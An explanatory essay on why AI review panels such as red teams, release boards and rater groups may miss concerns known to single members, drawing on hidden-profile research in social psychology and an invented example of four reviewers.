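# Why review panels overseeing AI outputs may miss what individual members know

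## Hidden profiles and the panels that judge AI outputs

A hidden profile is a decision in which each group member's own information favours a worse option, while everyone's information combined favours a better one. The term comes from social psychology, where Stasser coined it three years after he and Titus reported the founding experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Researchers have since divided facts in similar ways among students, physicians and members of supervisory boards. Groups that face a hidden profile mostly pick the worse option, although their members together hold the facts that could have changed their minds.

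Organisations that build or test AI systems also use panels to probe models for harmful behaviour, advise on whether to release them, or grade their answers. One member may know something that should change the panel's verdict, yet the panel may decide as if nobody knew it. Four decades of experiments offer evidence on how this happens and what reduces it, though very few studied AI panels.

### Which panels discuss and which only vote

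A red team is a group of people or AI models that looks for harmful or faulty behaviour in an AI system. They usually do this by using the system. In the definition given in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), for example, participants interact with a language model to help uncover such behaviour. Whether red teamers talk to each other varies widely between exercises. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. These range from live events with everyone present to small tasks that participants complete at different times. In some exercises, participants only write prompts. In others, separate people or models write the prompts, judge the responses and report the results, so whoever describes a failure to the developer may not be the one who saw it.

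A release review board decides whether a developer may deploy a model, or advises those who make that decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal advisory group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject. Members of a release review board can discuss the evidence before they take a position.

Groups of raters also label or score AI models' outputs. Researchers often combine their labels by majority vote or by adjudication, according to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). Adjudication means settling a disagreement by discussion or by a further reviewer. *Tiny Moves* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which two human raters worked without seeing each other's labels and an error counted only if both flagged it. The rule made sense for its purpose, which was to set a conservative standard for checking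 an AI judge, but an error that only one rater noticed was recorded as no error.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares two panels of AI models that grade machine-written descriptions of computer code. In CodeVisionary, several AI agents each write a report with a score and then negotiate towards a common score. SE-Jury combines independent verdicts into a single rating, without negotiation.

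Release boards can discuss, raters vote unless someone adjudicates, and red teams may discuss or vote. A vote records a conclusion but not the reason for it. If a rater marks an answer "unsafe" because she recognises a dangerous chemical, the other raters' labels don't change, and her knowledge counts as one opinion among several.

Meeting in person doesn't guarantee that members will exchange many reasons either. *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2007) cites a study of juries in which about a third held votes early and frequently. Another third went through the evidence first and then looked for the verdict that fitted it. The rest had no clear style.

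### Shared and unshared information

Information is shared if every member knows it before discussion and unshared if only one member does. Some facts fall in between, such as those known to two members out of four, but most of the experiments use the two extremes. An unshared fact that a member announces in the first minute still counts as unshared, because the terms describe what members knew before the meeting started.

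Here is an invented example. Four reviewers have to decide whether a company should release a customer-service model. All four have read the same summary, which contains three reassuring facts:

- The model refused nearly every request in a standard set of harmful prompts.
- It made fewer factual errors than the version now in use.
- An outside tester reported no serious failure.

Each reviewer also knows of one worrying flaw in the model that the others don't. The privacy reviewer has seen it reveal another customer's address late in a long conversation. The security reviewer knows it sometimes follows instructions planted in a web page. The language reviewer has found its refusals weaken in Portuguese, and the legal reviewer has seen it invent refund terms.

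Suppose every fact counts equally. Each reviewer sees three facts for release and one against, so each favours release. Together, however, the reviewers hold four facts against release and only three for it. If they vote without talking, all four vote for release, and no sensible voting rule would turn those votes into a refusal.

The arithmetic generalises. Let *n* be the number of reviewers, *s* the number of reassuring facts that all of them know, and *u* the number of concerns that each reviewer alone knows. A reviewer compares *s* with *u*, while the whole panel, if it pooled everything, would compare *s* with *n* × *u*. A hidden profile exists when

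*u* < *s* < *n* × *u*.

In the example, the three reassuring facts outnumber the one concern each reviewer knows, but not the panel's four concerns combined (1 < 3 < 4). With ten reviewers and one concern each, any number of reassuring facts from two to nine would produce a hidden profile. Adding people with separate knowledge therefore increases how much the panel can learn from discussion and how much it can miss by only voting.

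All four reviewers need to raise their concerns. If the security reviewer keeps quiet while the other three speak up, those three see a tie, and only the security reviewer knows that the facts stand four to three against. If each concern independently had a 70% chance of coming up, all four would come up in about 24% of meetings (0.7⁴). At 90% each, all four would come up in about 66%. These figures are an illustration rather than a prediction, since a real panel might well stop at a tie and ask for more tests.

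Equal weights are the least realistic part of the example. A single concern, such as a tester having obtained working instructions for a nerve agent, can outweigh any number of reassurances. A reviewer who knows this and understands what it means will oppose release from the start. The panel then has a lone objector, who may still fail to persuade anybody, rather than a hidden profile in the strict sense. Some remedies could help in one of these situations but do little in the other.

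Brodbeck and colleagues use the term "manifest profile" for the harmless counterpart of a hidden profile, a decision in which each member's own information already points to the option that the pooled facts support. Members can still learn from each other, but the group will choose correctly even if they exchange nothing. A good record of verdicts is therefore weak evidence that a panel pools its knowledge, because the panel may have faced only manifest profiles.

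An experimenter needs a full-information condition, in which every member receives all the facts at the start, to show that a group failed because its facts were divided and not because the task was too hard. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), which tests groups of AI models, uses this comparison to select tasks. It gives example thresholds, rejecting a task if accuracy before discussion is below 80% with full information or above 20% with divided information. Its formal definition of a hidden profile is looser than the usual one because it requires only that at least one member starts with the wrong answer while the pooled facts yield the right one.

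### The 1985 experiment

Stasser and Titus had students at Miami University read about three invented candidates for student body president and then meet in groups of four to choose one. Each candidate had 16 attributes, such as a position on dormitory visiting hours or a grade average. A separate sample had rated the attributes beforehand. Candidate A had eight positive, four neutral and four negative attributes. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative ones, so A was the best when all the attributes were considered.

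In the full-information condition, every member read everything. In the other two conditions, each member read ten items about each candidate. All four members saw A's four negative attributes, but each saw only two of the eight positive ones, and no two members saw the same pair. One condition steered the whole group towards B by giving each member all four of B's positive attributes and only one of its negative ones. Each member therefore saw two good points and four bad ones for A, but four good points and one bad one for B. The other condition steered two members towards B and two towards C. Stasser and Titus expected that a divided group would argue more and so uncover more of the facts.

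Each group had the information it needed. If each member had mentioned both of the good points they knew about A, the group would have heard all eight. The experimenters warned participants that their descriptions might be incomplete and that others might know different things. Participants recorded a private preference, returned the descriptions, and wrote down what they remembered before meeting to discuss.

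| Condition | Members preferring A / B / C before discussion | Groups choosing A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 67% / 17% / 17% | 83% / 11% / 6% |
| Divided facts, everyone steered to B | 25% / 61% / 14% | 24% / 71% / 5% |
| Divided facts, half steered to B and half to C | 21% / 46% / 33% | 12% / 53% / 35% |

With full information, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose A. With divided facts, seven of 38 (18%) did. Discussion moved members in the wrong direction. Where everyone had been steered to B, the share who preferred B rose from 61% before the meeting to 75% after it. Splitting members between B and C didn't bring the hoped-for benefit.

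All seven groups that chose A despite having divided facts began with at least two members who already preferred A. Across all the conditions, the candidate with the most initial support nearly always won. This happened in 24 of the 25 groups that began with a 3–1 split and in 13 of the 16 that began with a 2–1–1 split. Counting members' private preferences before the meeting would have predicted most of the outcomes.

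Stasser and Titus explained this by biased sampling. Members bring up only some of what they know, and a fact is more likely to come up if several people know it and if it supports what they already prefer. The evidence was indirect, because it came from what participants could recall before and after the meeting. After discussion, members of the groups with divided facts remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had all known from the start. They did not remember significantly more of the winner's bad points. This fits the explanation, but a recall test gives the same result whether nobody mentioned a fact or someone mentioned it and everyone forgot.

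Two further limits affect how the result can be applied. In this experiment, "best" means best supported by the facts the group held between them, and Stasser and Titus were explicit that it did not mean correct. A panel that pools everything its members know can still be wrong if none of them knows the crucial fact. Also, a third of the fully informed students preferred B or C before they talked, so participants evidently did not all weigh the attributes alike, and some of the disagreement may have been about taste.

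Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, dealt with the problem of taste by paying students for the right choice. They told students in advance which attributes were good, neutral or bad, and paid a dollar for each good attribute of the chosen candidate, minus 50 cents for each bad one. With attributes distributed as in 1985, the best candidate was worth $6 to each member and the rivals $2. Preferences before discussion became much more uniform, with 43 of 48 going to the candidate favoured by the partial information each member held. The groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. But when members could take their information sheets into the meeting, agreement on the best candidate was nearly complete.

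That last result complicates the usual explanation that people in groups are simply bad at sharing information. In a second experiment, Lightle and colleagues shortened the list so that groups could have solved a little over 75% of the hidden profiles if members had pooled what they remembered without bias, but the groups solved only 35%. The researchers attribute most of the gap to memory errors, because other members can correct a mistake about a shared fact but not about an unshared one. The first experiment involved only 24 students, whom the researchers reshuffled into new groups for each round, so it can't settle the matter. Still, the findings suggest that an AI panel whose members keep their test logs in front of them may do better than the laboratory groups did.

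### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the evidence comes from small laboratory groups, not from AI panels. The participants are usually students who meet once, for less than an hour, to choose between invented options. Brodbeck and colleagues report that usually between 0% and 30% of groups solve a hidden profile without help, across tasks in business, personnel selection, medical diagnosis and criminal investigation.

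Experience doesn't seem to prevent this problem. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases, sharing some facts with the whole team and dividing the others among its members. The teams were more likely to mention the shared facts, and mentioned them earlier. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) asked 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in groups of three, to choose a manager. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, eight (19%) chose the best candidate. All eight of the other board members who saw the complete profiles in a pre-test picked that candidate. Of the 35 groups that had a majority before discussion, 29 followed it. The groups were fairly confident that they had chosen well.

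This is probably the most relevant result, because board members are closer to a release review board than undergraduates are. But the board members had fifteen minutes and worked from memory, and nobody told them explicitly that their colleagues had different information. Reviewers of an AI model may have weeks and can run another test.

The solution rates also don't measure how often real panels face hidden profiles, because experimenters build the profiles on purpose. That frequency is hard to establish outside the laboratory, and Coffeng and colleagues point out that objectively measuring the quality of a real decision is difficult, if not impossible. The experiments give good reason to worry about an AI panel's verdict if the facts its members hold happen to form a hidden profile.

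### Three points at which knowledge is lost

In the example of the four reviewers, suppose the company releases the model and it starts giving out customers' addresses. The privacy reviewer knew about this problem, so what went wrong depends on how far her knowledge spread.

A panel member may never mention what she knows. Perhaps she forgot, thought it minor, or found that the others had agreed on release before her turn came. Brodbeck and colleagues describe groups that trade preferences to find the majority position, and note that this reduces the information they exchange. When raters only submit labels, whatever else they know goes unshared unless the form has room for it. In a red team with separate reporting roles, whoever writes the report may leave out a failure that a tester recorded.

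Or the privacy reviewer may have mentioned the leak, and the other members discounted it. They might have doubted that it was real, or decided that such long conversations were too rare to matter. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, isolated this kind of loss by having participants work alone. Participants first received one member's share of the facts and then read a record of a discussion in which every fact came up. They hardly ever solved the hidden profile, even though they had all the facts and no group to rush them to agreement. A rule that makes everyone speak would have ensured that the privacy reviewer raised her concern, but it would not have stopped the other members from discounting it.

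The remaining possibility is that the panel took the leak seriously and reported it, but the executive released the model anyway because other considerations outweighed it. This can happen wherever a panel only advises, and it need not be an error. The executive may reasonably judge that a filter will catch the leaks or that the benefits justify some risk. The 1985 experiment has no equivalent, because the group's choice there was final. This case is easy to confuse with one in which the panel left the leak out of its advice. If the panel wrote only "release with monitoring", the executive never learned about the addresses, so could not weigh the risk. The written advice would show which of the two happened, if someone kept it.

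## The view that discussion favours what everyone already knows

The other reviewers may never hear about the leaked addresses because only the privacy reviewer could tell them. All four know the reassuring facts, so any of them can bring one up. On this view, a panel can miss a decisive fact even if its members are honest and equally willing to talk. The result is shared-information bias, the tendency of groups to mention and repeat shared facts more than unshared ones.

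Much of the appeal of this explanation is how little it assumes. It needs no theory of motives or status, and it yields numbers.

### The sampling model

Suppose each person who knows a fact has probability *p* of mentioning it during a meeting, whatever anyone else does. That person leaves it out with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* people know the fact, the chance that all of them leave it out is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that it comes up is

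1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Stasser and Titus gave this reasoning in words. Cruz (1994), in *Modeling the Sharing and Integration of Information in Group Decision Making Discussions*, wrote it as a formula, where *p* is the probability that a person mentions a fact they know. Cruz then subtracted *p* to get how much more likely the group is to mention a fact that *n* people know than a fact that one person knows. In a group of two or more, this advantage disappears only if people never mention anything (*p* = 0) or always mention everything (*p* = 1).

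If *p* = 0.3 for each of the four reviewers, a reassuring fact that any of them can mention comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76. A concern that only one reviewer can mention comes up with probability 0.3. All four concerns come up in fewer than one meeting in a hundred (0.3⁴, or about 0.008). On average the panel hears 2.3 of the three reassuring facts and 1.2 of the four concerns, so the discussion favours release even though the facts as a whole weigh against it.

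| Chance that a reviewer mentions a fact he or she knows | A given reassuring fact comes up | A given concern comes up | All four concerns come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Enlarging the panel widens the gap. With ten reviewers and *p* still at 0.3, a fact that everyone knows comes up with probability 0.97, while a concern that only one reviewer holds stays at 0.30. Cruz's own experiment fits this pattern. Four-person groups in which 38% of the information was shared decided more accurately than both eight-person groups and groups in which 67% was shared.

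The same reasoning implies that facts known to more people tend to come up earlier. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 10% chance of raising it in any five-minute stretch. After 15 minutes, there is a 72% chance that a fact all four reviewers know has come up, compared with 27% for a fact only one knows. After 50 minutes, the chances are 99% and 65%. Unshared facts will also come up if the meeting goes on long enough, but a panel that stops as soon as it seems to agree will mostly have heard facts that all its members already knew.

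The panel goes wrong because a concern has only a 0.30 chance of being raised, and that chance would be no higher if nobody mentioned the reassuring facts. The 0.76 chance that a reassuring fact is mentioned does no harm by itself, because the reviewers all know the fact already and learn nothing from hearing it. Talk about shared facts is harmful only if it takes up time in which someone would have raised a concern, or if the repetition makes members surer of what they already think.

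The model's weakest assumption is that *p* is the same for every fact. Cruz points out that in a hidden profile, the shared facts support what members already prefer and the unshared facts count against it. Stasser and Titus thought that members would recall supporting facts more easily and would feel expected to argue for the option they preferred. If reviewers mention a reassuring fact with probability 0.4 and a concern with probability 0.2, each shared reassuring fact comes up 87% of the time and each unshared concern 20%. All four concerns come up in about one meeting in 600.

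This makes the 1985 result hard to interpret. The good points about the best candidate were known to few members and unwelcome to most, so the groups' failure doesn't show which of these two factors kept the points out of the discussion.

### How a widely known fact can count for more without discussion

In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) asked groups of three to judge students' course grades from short descriptions. Members first judged alone and then agreed on a group judgment. All three members knew some items of information in advance, while only one member knew certain other items.

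Researchers need many cases to measure how much a single item of information influences a judgment. They usually use regression to estimate, for example, how much the predicted grade changes when a student's attendance changes and everything else stays the same. They can then compare how much attendance influenced the group's judgments when all three members knew about it and when only one did.

Gigone and Hastie found that facts all three members of a group knew beforehand influenced the group's judgment more than facts only one member knew. They called this greater influence of facts that more members knew the common-knowledge effect. But once they controlled for the members' individual judgments, the number of members who had known a fact no longer affected its influence.

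Suppose a group of three predicts a student's grade by averaging its members' predictions. Members who know about the student's poor attendance predict 2.4, and those who don't predict 3.0. The group predicts 2.4 if all three know and 2.8 if only one does. Attendance lowers the group's prediction by 0.6 points when everyone knows about it and by 0.2 when one person does, even if nobody mentions it. Someone could calculate the group's prediction from the three individual predictions alone, without knowing who knew about the attendance.

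Collins, in *Group deliberation*, describes group judgment in stages: members form their own judgments from the information they have, may revise them during discussion, and then combine them. Discussion can correct for uneven knowledge at the revision stage if members tell each other what they know. In the grade task this stage seems to have added little, because the group judgments were no more accurate than the average of the members' judgments. Matching the average is still a respectable result, since some errors cancel out and an average is usually more accurate than a typical individual. Collins also cites a review of 50 years of research in which groups were typically about as accurate as their second-best member.

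Gigone and Hastie's result supports the idea that the number of people who know a fact matters, but it places part of the loss before the meeting. By the time the privacy reviewer speaks, three colleagues have already formed a view without knowing about the leak. Mentioning it helps only if they revise that view. Averaging the scores of raters who never talk can also produce the common-knowledge effect.

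It is less clear how far this applies to a release decision. Three people can easily compromise on a number, but there is no midpoint between releasing and not releasing. Under majority rule, a lone objector may have no influence on the outcome, rather than a one-third share.

The participants weren't aware that common knowledge was affecting how they used the information. Coffeng and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about the board members in their experiment and suggested that this lack of awareness might hinder improvement. This isn't surprising, since people can't notice that a fact is missing if they have never heard it.

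### What medical teams mentioned late

Larson and colleagues tested the sampling model on teams of physicians in 1996 and found the same preference for shared facts as in 1998. Symptoms that only one physician knew about tended to come up later in the discussion, when the others had probably begun to narrow down the diagnosis.

In the 1996 study, team leaders repeated substantially more of the case information than other members did, and they repeated unshared facts at a steadily increasing rate as the discussion went on. Larson and colleagues interpreted this as leaders managing the team's information. In the 1998 study, leaders also asked more questions than other members and repeated more of the shared facts throughout, but they became more likely than others to repeat unshared facts only as the discussion went on.

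A release board chair who repeats a concern could keep it from dropping out of the conversation after one mention. But the chair can't repeat a concern nobody has raised. Asking questions might draw it out, though the chair would need some idea of whom to ask.

The 1998 study also provides evidence on whether discussing shared facts is harmful. Teams' diagnoses became more accurate overall when they pooled more unshared facts, but not when they pooled more shared facts. Larson and colleagues found that repeating facts of either kind affected bias in the diagnoses but not their accuracy. This fits the reading of the model in which a first mention matters because it tells the others something new.

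In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000) came closer than either of these findings to showing that a team misses a diagnosis because its facts were divided among its members. They formed 24 teams, each with a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student. The members separately watched different versions of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient. Some information appeared in all three versions and some in only one. In half of the cases, a correct diagnosis depended on information from only one version.

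The teams mentioned shared information significantly more often than unshared information, and they made significantly more wrong diagnoses when the crucial facts were on separate tapes. The set-up resembles a panel whose members have each watched different test sessions with the same AI model. However, the experimenters put the teams together for the study, so members hadn't had time to learn what each colleague tends to notice. Status may also have played a part, because a medical student risks more by contradicting a resident than one physician does by contradicting another.

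### What the meta-analyses measured

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies with 3,189 groups. Groups that faced a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. "Eight times" could refer to chances or to odds. If fully informed groups succeed 80% of the time, dividing that chance by eight gives 10%, while dividing the odds by eight, from 4:1 to 1:2, gives 33%. Researchers usually pool yes-or-no outcomes as odds, so the milder reading is probably right. Even then, two in three groups facing a hidden profile would choose wrongly in this example.

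That comparison shows how much dividing information among members harms decisions, but it doesn't show that discussion caused the harm. To examine the discussion itself, Lu and colleagues looked at two measures of what groups talk about. Information coverage is the portion of the available facts that members mention. Discussion focus is the portion of the talk that members devote to unshared facts. Both were related to better decisions, but coverage was the stronger predictor.

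Coverage of the concerns and focus on them can differ widely. Suppose the four reviewers mention each of the three reassuring facts once and two of the four concerns once. They have covered half of the concerns, and two of their five remarks (40%) were about concerns. If they then repeat every reassuring fact four more times, focus falls to two remarks in 17 (12%), while coverage stays at half. A panel that discusses only the leak, at length, has a focus of 100% but has covered only one of the four concerns.

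The finding that coverage matters more is good news for panels that tend to go over familiar ground. They most need to check whether each member's concern has come up at all. Moving discussions online is unlikely to help, because Lu and colleagues found that it made no difference whether groups communicated by computer or face to face.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, covers a wider range of research. Its 72 studies of about 4,800 groups include both experiments that divided facts among members and research on how openly teams communicate in general. Two of its correlations matter most here, and they measure quite different things.

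In 23 studies of hidden-profile tasks, groups spent more of their discussion on shared than on unshared information, with a correlation of .69. Equal time would give a correlation near zero. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch convert the .69 to a difference of 1.38 standard deviations, exactly double the correlation. Doubling works well only for small correlations, and the standard formula, 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²), gives about 1.9. The bias is large by either figure, though it varied a good deal between studies, with most of the estimated correlations falling between .39 and .98.

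The bias was stronger when the task had no demonstrably right answer (.86) than when it had one (.62), though the higher figure comes from only four studies. This difference fits Stasser and Titus's model, which they intended mainly for decisions without an agreed way to prove an answer right. A decision about whether to release a model involves both kinds of question. Reviewers can test whether the model leaks addresses, but no test settles how many leaks are acceptable.

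The other correlation, from 25 studies, is .50 between how much a team discussed information that only one member had and how well the team performed. The square of .50 is .25, so about a quarter of the variation in performance goes along with sharing this information. General openness of communication was also associated with better performance, but less strongly, at .32.

Part of the .50 correlation may reflect a good starting position, so it should not be read as the gain from making people speak up. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams shared more information when more of their members could have reached the right decision without any discussion. Such teams are likely to perform well whatever they say to each other. The groups that succeeded in 1985 with facts divided among their members had a similar advantage.

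Across nine studies, teams of similar people shared more information than teams of dissimilar ones, though the correlation was modest (.22). This is perhaps the most troubling result for AI panels, because organisations choose members from different fields for their different knowledge. It suggests that a privacy specialist, a security specialist, a linguist and a lawyer may be less inclined to share what they know with each other than four privacy specialists would be. However, the four privacy specialists would have less to share because their knowledge overlaps more.

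### Whether a widely known fact deserves more weight

There is a reasonable argument for giving shared facts some preference. Four people can vouch for a fact they all know, while something only one person reports may be a misunderstanding or a slip of memory.

The argument is sound when the four testers found the flaw separately. Suppose testers are four times as likely to report a flaw when it exists as when it doesn't, and the panel starts out thinking the flaw is as likely as not. One report then makes the flaw 80% likely. Four independent reports raise the odds to 256 to one, or about 99.6%, so the panel would be wrong to give one report as much weight as four.

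But the four reviewers all read the reassuring facts in the same summary. If its writer misread a test result, all four have the same wrong fact, and their agreement adds nothing to the evidence. In the laboratory tasks, too, a fact on all the sheets is no better supported than a fact on one, because the experimenters hand out every fact. Groups that neglect the unshared facts in these tasks can't defend their choice by saying the shared facts were better supported, though participants may be following a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

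Corroboration matters more when people work from memory, as the students in Lightle and colleagues' study mostly did. It would then be sensible to trust one colleague's recollection less than something everyone remembers. If a reviewer brings the test log to the meeting, the others lose most of this reason to doubt what the reviewer reports.

A lack of corroboration also means little unless the other reviewers have looked for the same problem. If the security reviewer tested only in English, his failure to notice weak refusals in Portuguese is no evidence that they don't occur. Even reviewers who look can miss a rare fault. If a model reveals an address in one long conversation out of 50, and three other reviewers try ten such conversations each, there is about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that none of them sees a leak.

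At most, then, the argument justifies giving a lone report less weight until someone checks it, not leaving it out of the discussion. A panel that never hears of the leak can't check it, and rerunning the conversation with an AI model may take only a few minutes.

### Whether the bias is large enough to explain the failures

Another objection is that groups do favour shared facts, but less than the theory suggests. A meta-analysis of 20 publications, with 45 independent effects, found that groups discussed more shared than unshared information, but that the gap was smaller than expected, particularly when groups chose among few options and had less than 30 minutes. The gap also tended to be smaller in hidden-profile tasks than in tasks where the options were equally attractive.

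This is hard to reconcile with a correlation of .69 unless the studies differed, as did what researchers counted. Repeating a shared fact adds to a measure of discussion time but not to a count of which facts came up. A release board may be among the milder cases because it chooses only between yes and no. The result about time is harder to explain with the sampling model, because longer meetings should help unshared facts catch up with shared ones. One possible reason is that experimenters who allow more time also give groups more facts to discuss.

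Reducing the bias would not solve the panel's problem, however. If the four reviewers had no bias, each concern would come up as readily as each reassuring fact, with probability 0.76, but all four concerns would still come up in only a third of meetings. The panel needs to hear nearly all the concerns, and treating shared and unshared facts equally is not enough to ensure that.

The objection is more damaging to the claim that the bias explains why groups fail. Groups often choose wrongly in hidden-profile tasks, so if they show less of the bias there, an imbalance in what they talk about can hardly be the whole reason. Something else must be limiting how much information they cover or impairing how members use the facts they hear.

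The common-knowledge effect doesn't always appear. Myers (2018), in *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect*, found no evidence of it in two experiments where participants had partly conflicting interests. In one, 117 students in groups of three chose between two options. Each student had an incentive to choose correctly, but also to get the option they leaned towards, whether or not it was correct. Two items of information helped to predict the correct option, and in some groups only one member knew one of them.

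Members of a release board may well have such mixed interests, for example if one answers for the launch date and another for safety. Myers suggests that conflict could make groups rely less on what everyone already knows. But the experiment had only 39 groups across three conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The task was also much easier than a typical hidden profile, because only one useful item could go missing. If four panel members each hold a different necessary concern, the panel can fail when any one of those concerns goes unmentioned.

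A 1990 experiment by Boster, Hale and Mongeau, which Cruz describes, gives more direct evidence that a group's choice depends on more than which facts get mentioned. They adapted the 1985 task to the choice of an assistant professor, with two candidates instead of three, and made the task more attractive for some groups to increase their effort. Groups given the less attractive version did about as badly as those in 1985. With the more attractive version, 60% of the groups that initially favoured the worse candidate chose the better one. Yet the unshared facts were equally likely to come up in both versions.

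If mentioning an unshared fact were enough, the two sets of groups should have decided alike. Cruz considers two explanations for why they did not. The more motivated groups may have repeated the unshared facts more often, and a record of whether each fact came up would not show that repetition. Alternatively, members of the less motivated groups may have heard the same facts but given more weight to those that supported the candidate they already preferred.

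## The view that members weigh facts by the answer they already prefer

A group can hear every fact and still choose wrongly if its members rate a fact as more important or credible because it supports the option they already prefer. This is called preference-consistent evaluation. The less motivated groups in the 1990 experiment may have heard the facts they needed and discounted them in this way.

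Reviewers don't have to discount each other's concerns much to change a verdict. Suppose all four raise their concerns, and each gives their own full weight but the other three only a fraction *d* of the weight they deserve. Each then weighs three reassuring facts against 1 + 3*d* concerns. If *d* is below two-thirds, all four vote for release, even though nobody held anything back. A larger panel can tolerate more discounting, provided everyone speaks. With ten reviewers, one concern each and the same three reassuring facts, *d* would have to be below 2/9 for them all to favour release.

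Members can weigh facts by the answer they already prefer without being dishonest. Brodbeck and colleagues cite research finding that individuals tend to accept a supporting fact at face value but check a contrary one for flaws. Most reports have some flaw, so the ones people check look worse. A reviewer who thinks the model is safe may ask whether the conversation with the leak was realistic, but never ask the same about the conversations in which nothing leaked.

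Discounting contrary facts is sometimes reasonable, because a reviewer with strong evidence that a model is safe has grounds to suspect that a single contrary report is a mistake. But in a hidden profile, a reviewer's first preference rests on only some of the facts. A reviewer who uses that preference to discount the other facts counts the first ones twice, once as evidence for release and again as a reason to disbelieve the evidence against release.

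### Giving one person all the facts

In experiments by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, people working alone read one member's share of the facts about job candidates and said which one they preferred. They then read the transcript of an invented discussion that contained every fact but reached no decision. They rated how important and credible each fact was and how far it counted for or against the candidate, and made a final choice.

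Most participants whose first share of facts pointed to the best candidate chose that candidate at the end, while most of those whose first share pointed to a worse one failed to find the best candidate. Both groups rated facts that supported their first preference more favourably than facts that contradicted it, and this bias helped preserve the first choice whether it was good or bad. The bias in the ratings statistically accounted for the tendency to stay with a wrong first choice. This suggests but does not prove that the bias caused the tendency, since participants who had already decided to stay may have adjusted their ratings to match.

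Schulz-Hardt later joined Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues in criticising this design. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (2010), they pointed out that the transcript recorded other members confirming each shared fact. Participants whose initial facts pointed to the wrong choice therefore saw other people confirm the facts supporting it. The conversational format may also have made the facts harder to combine.

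Their first experiment compared the influence of students' first preferences with that of other members' confirmation. Some students began with facts that favoured candidate C, while the facts that other members confirmed in the transcript favoured B. The full set of facts favoured A. Of these students, 58% stayed with C, 23% switched to A and only 19% switched to B, so the first preference evidently mattered more than confirmation. However, the researchers didn't rotate the attributes among the candidates, so students may have stayed with C because it was more appealing than intended.

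The second experiment did rotate them, and it replaced the transcript with three plain lists of facts, one for each member of an imaginary group. The experimenters said that one candidate was clearly the best and offered cinema vouchers for identifying that candidate.

| What participants did | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Alone: read one misleading list, chose, then read the other two | 25% (4 of 16) |
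| Alone: read all three lists before choosing | 78% (14 of 18) |
| Alone: read one combined list without repeats | 87% (13 of 15) |
| In groups of three: each read one list, chose, then discussed | 7% (1 of 15) |
| In groups of three: each read the combined list, chose, then discussed | 100% (5 of 5) |

People who read the three lists before choosing did about three times as well as those who had already made a choice from one list. The less successful participants also read that list by itself first, under a heading that called it their own information, and people tend to trust their own information more. It is unclear from the experiment which of these differences caused the worse results. The distinction hardly matters for an AI panel, because a reviewer who tests a model separately reads their own results first, thinks of them as their own, and usually forms a view.

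Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because participants could study the lists for as long as they needed. Yet Lightle and colleagues found that groups nearly always agreed on the best candidate when members kept their information sheets. The results may differ because that study gave every attribute a fixed monetary value, which made it hard for members to dismiss an unwelcome fact as unimportant. Reviewers of an AI model can do so more easily, since no one gives them a monetary value for a leaked address.

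### A small bias in the ratings

Later ratings complicate the explanation. In *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) had students choose between two applicants for a job in a travel agency. Each student then read three more sheets, supposedly from the other people in the room. These repeated most of what the student already knew and added nine new facts against the student's choice and three in its favour, so the chosen applicant always turned out to be the worse one. Of the 116 students whose answers counted, 44% switched to the better applicant.

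The researchers compared the students' ratings with those of people who had no preference. Students favoured facts that supported their choice, but by an average of only 0.17 points on scales that spanned six or seven. The bias was 0.25 points for facts they already knew. For the new facts, which should have changed their minds, it was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero.

Rothmund and colleagues note that people may weigh facts in their own way before they choose. Even the bias on familiar facts may therefore not result from the choice. Someone who values friendliness will pick the friendlier applicant and rate friendliness as important, which is a matter of taste rather than an error.

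Students who heard that most of the others agreed with them showed more bias in rating the new facts than those who heard they were in a minority. They also found the better applicant less often (22% against 56%). Biased ratings accounted for part of that gap, but some students in the minority may just have gone along with a majority that happened to be right.

If people rate new facts fairly and still choose wrongly, they may be failing to combine the facts. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* provides some support for this, as participants who listed and organised all the information were more likely to find the best option. A reviewer could agree that the address leak, the planted instructions and the invented refund terms are each serious, but never weigh them together against the case for release.

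### Groups without the usual group problems

Experiments on individuals show that people can fail even without discussion, but they don't rule out that discussion also does harm. *Process gains in group decision making* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) compared how well members chose before discussion, how well ordinary groups chose after it, and how well groups chose under a modified procedure that left only the obstacles within individuals.

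Ordinary groups did better than their members had done before discussion, so talking helped, though improvement was easy because hardly anyone starts with the right answer in a hidden profile. Groups using the modified procedure did better still, so something about ordinary discussion was limiting performance. Even these groups left some hidden profiles unsolved.

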